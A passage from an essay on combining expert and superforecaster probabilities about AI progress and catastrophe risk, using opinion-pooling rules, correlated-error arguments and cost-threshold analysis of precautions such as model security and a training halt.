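Even someone who believes in such a connection should move only a little. Suppose there is a 20% chance that whichever group is better at predicting AI's test scores is also better at predicting catastrophe. Otherwise its record on the tests says nothing about catastrophe, and the weights stay at 50%. With the experts at 78% on test scores, their weight on catastrophe would be:

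*0.2 × 78% + 0.8 × 50% ≈ 56%*

If the outsider used 95% instead, the answer would be 59%. The 20% is invented, but the true figure would have to be much higher for the outsider to decide whom to believe about AI risk from three test results.

Superforecasters may also have learned from their mistake. In a LEAP survey in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms all but the best professionals at nearly all nonphysical work and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier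 than the experts did.

The superforecasters' old forecasts were too low, but an outsider who adjusts their new ones upward for that reason may be correcting an error they no longer make. Which of the two groups you trust now makes little difference to how fast you should expect AI to improve.

People who are worried about AI can be good at predicting its progress too. Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, analyzed 421 people's forecasts for 2025. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. These are some of their median forecasts:

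| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's respondents predicted most AI test results well, but were less accurate about how the world would respond. They expected only about half the revenue the companies reached, so they didn't exaggerate everything. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so once again a good year of forecasting doesn't show whose long-range view is better. The organizers recruited mostly through a newsletter and social media and had no comparable group of skeptics, so the survey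 can't show that worried people forecast better than anyone else.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for writing about superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. An outsider who again starts by trusting both groups equally would raise the experts' weight on this kind of question to 90% if Bostrom has affirmed it, but lower it only to 48% if he hasn't.

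### Why a thousand experts can count as two

Surveys and open letters lead people to count the experts on each side. This can mislead, as Goldman illustrates with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. Once you know the guru's opinion, you learn nothing more from hearing followers repeat it, however many there are.

The followers don't have to be completely obedient for this to be true. A second opinion adds evidence only if the second person had some chance of catching the first one's mistake. Suppose an expert endorses a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 2. A colleague agrees with the expert 90% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. The chance that both endorse it is then 72% if it is true and 36% if it is false, so the ratio is still 2. If the colleague instead checks, and agrees with 90% of the expert's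 true claims but only 45% of the false ones, the chances become 72% and 18%, and the ratio doubles to 4.

When people judge independently, the majority can be much more reliable than any one of them, a discovery usually credited to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If 99 people each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Elga accepts the consequence that if 99 independent peers disagree with you about a sum, your own answer should hardly count.

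Most groups of experts are somewhere between Condorcet's voters and the guru's followers. Suppose each expert's estimate contains an error of the same typical size, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*. If you average *n* of these estimates, the result is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

With a correlation of 0, everyone counts in full. With a correlation of 1, they all make the same error and count as one person. Here are some values in between:

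| Experts | Correlation of 0.01 | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a thousand experts count as about two, and adding another million would make almost no difference, because averaging cancels out their individual errors but not the ones they share. Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 count more than twice as much as those thousand. Goldman reaches a similar conclusion without the formula, saying he wouldn't trust creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists.

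The correlation has to be between the experts' errors, which is different from how much they agree. Astronomers agree on the date of the next eclipse because they are all correct. Measuring the errors requires knowing the answer, so nobody can calculate *r* for forecasts about 2100. Within each camp, *r* is probably well above zero, because members often have the same training, friends and reading.

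On the tournament's shorter-term forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so some of their errors cancelled out. But experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI and overestimated climate technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an earlier experiment, run from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark. Because both groups can make the same mistake, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

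An outsider therefore gains more from looking for different kinds of experts than from looking for more of them. If a security engineer, a labor historian and a machine learning researcher reach similar conclusions for different reasons, their agreement is probably stronger evidence than a letter signed by a thousand people in one field.

### Builders, forecasters and economists

An outsider can trust different experts on different questions. Elga points out that you can consider someone your equal at arithmetic but not on euthanasia. Debates about AI also combine questions that require different knowledge.

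People who build AI should know the most about what it can do, and they sometimes see models long before the public does. They deserve extra weight on whether very capable systems will arrive, although superforecasters' views on this are now so similar to theirs that it makes little difference which group you trust more. Those who train and test models also have the most direct evidence about whether a system pursues goals nobody intended.

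Whether safeguards will fail depends on how companies behave under pressure, how quickly governments react and how good the security is. Knowing how to train a neural network is limited preparation for judging these, and the Hugging Face break-in suggests that even a leading AI company can get security wrong. Superforecasters are used to asking how often institutions do what people fear or hope they will. People who have protected computer networks or run nuclear plants may know more about how safeguards fail in practice, but they are rarely asked to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

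Judging whether a disaster would be permanent also takes different knowledge. A biologist might know how likely a pandemic is to leave survivors, but not whether those survivors could rebuild an economy. Nobody has a track record on that question, so an outsider should weight the experts close to equally unless one of them can give reasons an outsider can check.

In the jobs debate, an outsider might ask AI researchers what machines will be able to do and ask economists how those abilities would affect work. Economists know why total employment can recover after machines take over some tasks, which is easy to miss when looking only at the tasks. They have less of an advantage in estimating how fast businesses will adopt AI, because that depends partly on features of the technology, such as whether a firm has to reorganize its work before it can use an AI agent.

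This division of labor fails if the two groups have different machines in mind, as they may have had in Karger and colleagues' survey. An outsider should therefore read the economists' reasons for forecasting lower growth, rather than trust the forecast just because growth is their subject. If they expect slow growth because electricity took decades to spread, the outsider can ask whether software that can help install itself would face the same delays. If they expect it because power stations and chip factories take years to build, the argument could hold however capable the software is.

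## How should an outsider combine the camps' probabilities and act on them?

An outsider might give the worried camp and the skeptics equal weight on AI risk because no track record favors either. Averaging the camps' median estimates from the 2023 study, 20% and 0.12%, gives about 10%, but another respectable method gives 1.7%. That difference can determine whether an expensive precaution looks worthwhile.

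### Five rules

A rule for turning several people's probabilities into one is called opinion pooling. The most familiar rule is the weighted average. If *w* is the weight on the worried camp:

*pooled probability = w × 20% + (1 − w) × 0.12%*

With equal weights, this is 10.06%.

The geometric mean of odds multiplies the odds instead of adding the probabilities. For two people with equal weight, it is the square root of the product:

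*pooled odds = √(1/4 × 1/832) ≈ 1/58*

The pooled odds correspond to a probability of 1.7%. The worried camp's odds are about 14 times the pooled odds, which are about 14 times the skeptics'. If the weights are unequal, you raise each person's odds to the power of their weight before multiplying.

The median is the middle estimate. For two people it equals the average, but for two camps it can change sharply when one person switches sides. If three people say 20% and two say 0.12%, the median is 20%, but it drops to 0.12% if one of the three joins the other two. At the end of the 2023 study, the highest estimate among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%. The median of all 22 was therefore 2.2%, and the other 20 people's exact estimates did not affect it.

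Roger Cooke's method sets the weights by testing the experts. They answer questions from their field to which the organizers know the answers, giving a middle estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the truth. According to Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, two scores determine an expert's weight:

*weight ∝ accuracy × informativeness*

Accuracy measures how well the expert's stated confidence matches the results, and informativeness is higher when the ranges are narrower. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth for only four out of ten questions, the accuracy score is almost zero, because ranges that each had a 90% chance of containing the truth would do that badly less than once in 6,000 tries. Narrow ranges can't make up for this, since halving their width only about doubles the informativeness score.

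The last rule, extremizing, adjusts a pooled figure by pushing it away from 50%:

*new odds = (pooled odds)^k, where k is greater than 1*

With *k* = 1.5, the geometric mean of 1.7% becomes 0.23%.

### When each rule is right

The average is exactly right when one of several alternatives holds and you don't know which. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the example of a claim about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the claim has a 30% chance of being true of one and an 80% chance for the other, and the two meanings are equally likely, its probability is 55%.

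Dietrich and List are less favorable to averaging in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014). They think it can be justified as a fair procedure, but not as the best way to use the evidence. They recommend the geometric mean when everyone has the same information but interprets it differently, and multiplying the odds when each person has private information.

In Aumann's coin example, if both people see heads on their private flips, each estimates a two-thirds chance of heads on the next flip. Any average of their estimates is also two-thirds, but someone who knew about both flips would say three-quarters. This gap is the usual argument for extremizing. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends some form of averaging when experts' evidence mostly overlaps, and something closer to adding up their evidence when it doesn't.

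Extremizing can also push in the wrong direction. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) uses the example of rain in Phoenix, where everyone might agree that it rains on 10% of days. Suppose two forecasters have independent evidence and both say 30%. Each has found a reason to raise the 10%, so their combined estimate should be about 62%. Averaging their forecasts gives 30%, which counts the dry climate twice, and extremizing makes the mistake worse by moving the figure toward zero. Evidence should move an estimate away from the starting point, which isn't always 50%.

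The two AI camps have mostly read the same arguments, so there is little reason to extremize. Choosing between the average and the geometric mean is harder. Dietrich and List recommend the geometric mean when people share information. But much of the disagreement comes from rival views of the world, and an outsider who thinks one of these views is roughly right should average. A reasonable compromise is to take the median or geometric mean within each camp, where people share a view and differ by smaller errors, and then take a weighted average of the two camps' results.

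### What the rules do to smaller questions

Averaging gives the same total however you divide up a question. Suppose the worried camp's 20% consists of 19% for an AI takeover and 1% for deliberate misuse, the skeptics' 0.12% consists of 0.02% and 0.10%, and the two kinds of catastrophe don't overlap. The averages for the two kinds are 9.51% and 0.55%, which add up to 10.06%, the same as the average of 20% and 0.12%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds and converting back to probabilities gives 0.68% and 0.32%, which add up to 1.0%, but applying the same method to the camps' totals gives 1.7%.

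The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* treats this as a decisive objection to the geometric mean. Rescaling the pooled figures to add up to 100% still gives a risk of catastrophe of about 1.0%, so the answer depends on how finely someone divided the question.

The post also objects that one unreliable person can drag the geometric mean down as far as they like by giving a tiny number. In the survey described earlier, seeing the odds of other rare events brought the public's median estimate down to one in 30 million. If the skeptics' estimate fell to the same figure, the geometric mean would drop from 1.7% to 0.009%, while the average would stay at about 10%. But a single high number can distort the average. A commenter on the post imagines asking ten people for the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, so the average is about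 one in 100, which makes a ticket look well worth buying.

No rule for combining probabilities preserves independence in every case. One objection to averaging, listed in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017), is that two events can be independent in each expert's opinion but dependent in the average. Dietrich and List reply that the geometric mean has the same problem, and that it isn't always a fault. In practice, it is better to pool people's conclusions than the steps that lead to them. Carla and Dev, who split the argument for an AI catastrophe into four steps, reached 26% and 1.8%, which average 13.9%. Averaging their answers at each step and then multiplying gives 8.6%, because it mixes Carla's view of one step with Dev's view of the next.

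### Does it matter whether you pool or update first?

Suppose a warning sign has a 50% chance of appearing if AI will cause a catastrophe and a 5% chance if it won't, a likelihood ratio of 10. It appears, and both camps update. An outsider could pool their new estimates, or could have pooled the old ones and then updated the result:

| | Before | After: update, then pool | After: pool, then update |
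|---|---|---|---|
| Worried camp | 20% | 71% | |
| Skeptics | 0.12% | 1.2% | |
| Average | 10% | 36% | 53% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 15% | 15% |

Unlike the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean gives the same answer whether people update on new evidence before or after their probabilities are combined. This property is called external Bayesianity. Dietrich and List value it because otherwise someone could influence the result by choosing when to reveal information. The weights can be unequal but must add up to one, according to *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015). Extremizing makes them add up to more than one, so it destroys the property. For a yes-or-no question, the median of an odd number of people's probabilities also has the property, because the probabilities stay in the same order when everyone updates on equally strong evidence.

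*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that only a formula that adopts one expert's view can have this property and also give consistent totals when you divide up a question. The paper notes that some statisticians doubt this matters, because a pooled opinion isn't any one person's belief and needn't behave like one.

The conflict in the table disappears if the outsider also updates the weights when the warning sign appears. The worried camp gave the sign a 14% chance of appearing and the skeptics gave it 5%, so its appearance is also evidence about which camp to trust, just as the AI test scores were for experts and superforecasters. The worried camp's weight rises from 50% to 73%. With the new weights, the average of 71% and 1.2% is 53%, the same result as pooling first.

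### Keeping both camps in view

Remembering both estimates and their weights, rather than only the 10%, also lets an outsider adjust the combined estimate after learning which experts are more reliable. If every expert said 10%, learning this would change nothing. With two camps, an outsider who came to trust the worried camp nine times as much as the skeptics would go to 18%, and one who came to trust the skeptics nine times as much would go to 2%, even if neither camp changed its mind.

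A published average should therefore come with the number of people whose estimates fall near each end of the range. A reader who sees only "10%" might look for evidence that the risk is a little higher or lower, when the most useful evidence would show which camp understands AI better.

### What tests of accuracy show

Simple pooling rules usually perform about equally well when researchers test them on questions with known answers. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compares ways of combining ten AI-generated forecasts for each of 1,610 questions. The mean had a Brier score (average squared error, so lower is better) of 0.1140, and the median had 0.1138. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments, found that the median generally did better than the mean, probably because outliers affect it less. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic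 Beliefs* (2026) describes its preference for averaging log-odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, as "empirical, not formal".

The weights seem to matter more than the formula. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, combined pairs of AI forecasters and checked how often a pair did at least as well as the best single forecaster in its group, which was never one of the two:

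| | Equal weights | Weights learned from past questions |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 6.2% | 28.1% |
| Averaging log-odds | 4.6% | 7.5% |

The learned weights didn't have to add up to one, so they could also correct forecasts that were too high or too low overall.

The evidence on human experts favors Cooke's method, which weights experts by their performance on test questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts. When they set the weights using about 80% of the test questions and scored the results on the rest, performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the studies. About three-quarters of the experts were so badly calibrated that a standard statistical test would reject their stated confidence.

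Much of the benefit came from asking experts for ranges. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. Their middle estimates averaged 533, but combining their full ranges and then taking the middle gave a figure close to 200, even with equal weights. Across all the studies, averaging the middle estimates produced errors about 1.65 times as large as those from Cooke's method, and 1.46 times as large as those from combining full ranges with equal weights.

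Cooke's weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets, seven experts' weights varied between zero and 100 percent depending on which test questions the researchers used. For AI risk, the larger problem is finding test questions that measure the right skill. Weights based on the 2022 tournament's results so far would be nearly equal for experts and superforecasters.

These tests are little help in combining 20% with 0.12%, because the rules give nearly the same answer on ordinary questions. For 30% and 60%, the average is 45% and the geometric mean of odds is 44.5%. Researchers would need dozens of resolved questions on which two camps disagreed this much to find out whether the average (10%) or the geometric mean of odds (1.7%) is the better answer.

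### When is a precaution worth its cost?

An outsider who has to make a decision may not need to settle on a pooling rule. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and would remove a share *s* of an expected loss. If the loss would be *L* and has probability *p*, the precaution saves *p × s × L* on average. It is worth taking if this is more than *c*, or in other words if:

*p > c / (s × L)*

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, less than ten years of the world's current output, and a precaution would remove 1% of the expected loss. Then *s × L* is $10 trillion. If the precaution costs $100 billion, the threshold is 1%, and acting is justified whether we use the average of 10% or the geometric mean of 1.7%. If it costs $500 billion, the threshold is 5%, and acting is justified only if we use the average.

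Tammet and colleagues show that for two people with equal weight, the average and the geometric mean always fall on the same side of 50%. The choice of rule matters here only because precautions against disasters have such low thresholds. How much you trust each camp matters too. This table shows the smallest weight on the worried camp that would justify acting:

| Threshold | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
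|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 40% |
| 5% | 25% | 71% |

An outsider who averages the camps' probabilities should still pay for the $500 billion precaution if they think the skeptics are probably right but give the worried camp at least a quarter of the weight.

A choice is robust if it is worth making whichever camp is right. At the skeptics' 0.12%, this precaution justifies spending only $12 billion, so expensive measures usually aren't robust unless they have other benefits. If a measure brings benefits worth *b* even without a catastrophe, the threshold becomes *(c − b) / (s × L)*. The measures most likely to be robust are therefore those whose other benefits nearly cover their cost. These may be much too small if the worried camp is right, so finding one doesn't settle whether to do more.

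### When to wait for evidence

Waiting is useful only if the evidence could change the decision. Suppose the outsider averages the camps' probabilities and can wait to see whether the earlier warning sign appears. If it does, which has about a 10% chance, the pooled risk rises to 53%. If it doesn't, the risk falls to 5.6%. Both figures are above the 5% threshold for the $500 billion precaution, so the outsider would act either way and has no reason to wait.

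If the precaution costs $800 billion, the threshold is 8% and the sign matters. Acting now is worth about $206 billion on average. Waiting and acting only if the sign appears is worth about $427 billion, because it usually avoids the cost, but this assumes the precaution works just as well later. If it loses half its effect, waiting is worth only $175 billion. In this example, waiting is better only if the precaution keeps at least 56% of its effect.

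### When everyone agrees for opposite reasons

A policy that both camps support can still be a risky choice, because their support may rest on contradictory beliefs. Suppose the worried camp supports a government AI laboratory because it would keep dangerous models away from companies, while the skeptics support it because it would make cheap tools for hospitals. Each camp is 80% confident in its own reason and gives the other's a 10% chance of being right. If the reasons are independent and either one would justify the laboratory, both camps see an 82% chance that it is worth building. But if each camp is right about the other's reason and overconfident about its own, each reason has a 10% chance of being right, and the chance that the laboratory is worth building is only 19%.

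Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that agreement of this kind shouldn't count as a reason for society to adopt a policy. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test for a related problem. They accept agreement that rests on different tastes because tastes, unlike beliefs, can't be mistaken. Unanimous support should therefore count only if everyone would still support the policy under at least one shared set of beliefs.

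Suppose an AI company and the public agree to relax a safety rule. The company gains $1 billion at the public's expense but has to pay the public $10 billion if there is an accident. The company puts the chance of an accident at 2% and the public at 20%, so both expect to profit. But the company profits on average only if the chance is below 10%, and the public only if it is above 10%. The deal is therefore a bet, because no shared probability would justify it for both.

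The government laboratory passes this test because everyone would support it under either camp's beliefs. An outsider therefore still has to ask about people's reasons. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, also suggest that the test may be too narrow for people who can't put a single probability on an event, as many can't with AI risk.

Agreement on a precaution is more trustworthy when the camps want the same things and disagree only about one probability. In that case, a precaution worth taking at both 0.12% and 20% is also worth taking at every probability in between.

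### Very large stakes

The threshold formula can justify almost anything if the loss is large enough. Suppose someone counts all the generations that might never be born and puts the loss at a million times $1,000 trillion. The $100 billion precaution would then be worthwhile at a probability of one in 100 million. The difference between the camps would no longer matter, and neither would most other evidence. An opponent could use the same formula to reject the precaution by arguing that it has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a different catastrophe, for example by delaying a useful technology. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well enough to choose between these arguments.

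One response is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff. But a risk of 0.12% by 2100 is only about 1 in 60,000 in any one year, so whether it falls below the cutoff may depend on whether it is stated per year or over the whole period. Another response is to cap the loss, but then some enormous disasters count as no worse than smaller ones.

An outsider can at least check whether a precaution still looks worthwhile when counting only the deaths of people alive today. The skeptics' estimate, a 0.12% chance of killing all of them, amounts to about ten million deaths on average. That is enough to justify some precautions without considering future generations.

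### A policy on jobs

In an invented example, a pessimist gives a 60% chance to a large and lasting fall in the demand for labor, and an optimist gives it 3%. A government is considering a guaranteed income, which would cost the economy $200 billion a year in lost output and would prevent $500 billion a year of hardship if the fall happened. The policy is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of the fall exceeds 40%. Averaging the two estimates gives 31.5%, and taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 18%, so neither method supports starting now.

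The government could instead spend $5 billion a year on being ready, with a payment system and a law that starts the payments automatically if workers' total pay falls for two years. Because of the delay, this would prevent only $400 billion of hardship a year. Here are the expected gains and losses in billions of dollars a year:

| | Optimist (3%) | Pessimist (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start the payments now | −185 | +100 |
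| Prepare, and pay only if needed | +1 | +115 |

Preparing is a robust choice, and with these numbers even the pessimist prefers it. Only someone who put the chance above 65% would rather start now. The figures don't include other reasons for a guaranteed income, such as reducing poverty among people whose jobs are safe.

Waiting would do little harm here because a fall in pay would be visible and the government could still help people afterward. The unemployment rate would be a poor trigger, though, because it leaves out people who have given up looking for work. A pessimist might also worry that the owners of the machines would get the law repealed once most people had lost their bargaining power.

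### A policy on AI risk

For AI risk, compare three policies, again with invented costs and a loss of $1,000 trillion. Better security against the theft of AI models would cost $50 billion, bring $45 billion of ordinary benefits and remove 0.5% of the expected loss. A one-year halt to training more capable models would cost $2 trillion and remove 5%. The third policy is to spend $20 billion preparing for a halt, including ways to check that other countries comply, and to begin it only if the earlier warning sign appears. The halt would then be half as effective. These are the expected results in billions of dollars:

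| | If the risk is 0.12% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Better security | +1 | +995 |
| Halt now | −1,940 | +8,000 |
| Prepare, and halt only after the warning sign | −106 | +2,200 |

Better security is the only policy that is worthwhile on both camps' estimates, and it doesn't rule out either of the others. An outsider who averages the two estimates should prefer preparing a halt to doing nothing if they give the worried camp more than about 5% of the weight, and should prefer halting now if they give it more than about 24%. Unlike in the jobs example, preparing isn't best for everybody, because a delayed halt is so much less effective.

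These results depend heavily on the share of the loss that a halt would remove. If other countries carried on and a halt removed only 1% of the loss, halting now would only break even at a risk of 20%. Two people who agree about the danger could therefore disagree about the policy. Better security would help too, since Christiano worries that other countries could steal the models during a slowdown.

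The skeptics would also object to the trigger. The warning sign would raise their probability to 1.2%, but the delayed halt is worthwhile only above 8%. To raise their probability from 0.12% to 8%, the sign would need a likelihood ratio of about 72 instead of 10. The camps could agree in advance on a sign that strong, but the worried camp would have to accept the risk of it appearing too late for a halt to help.
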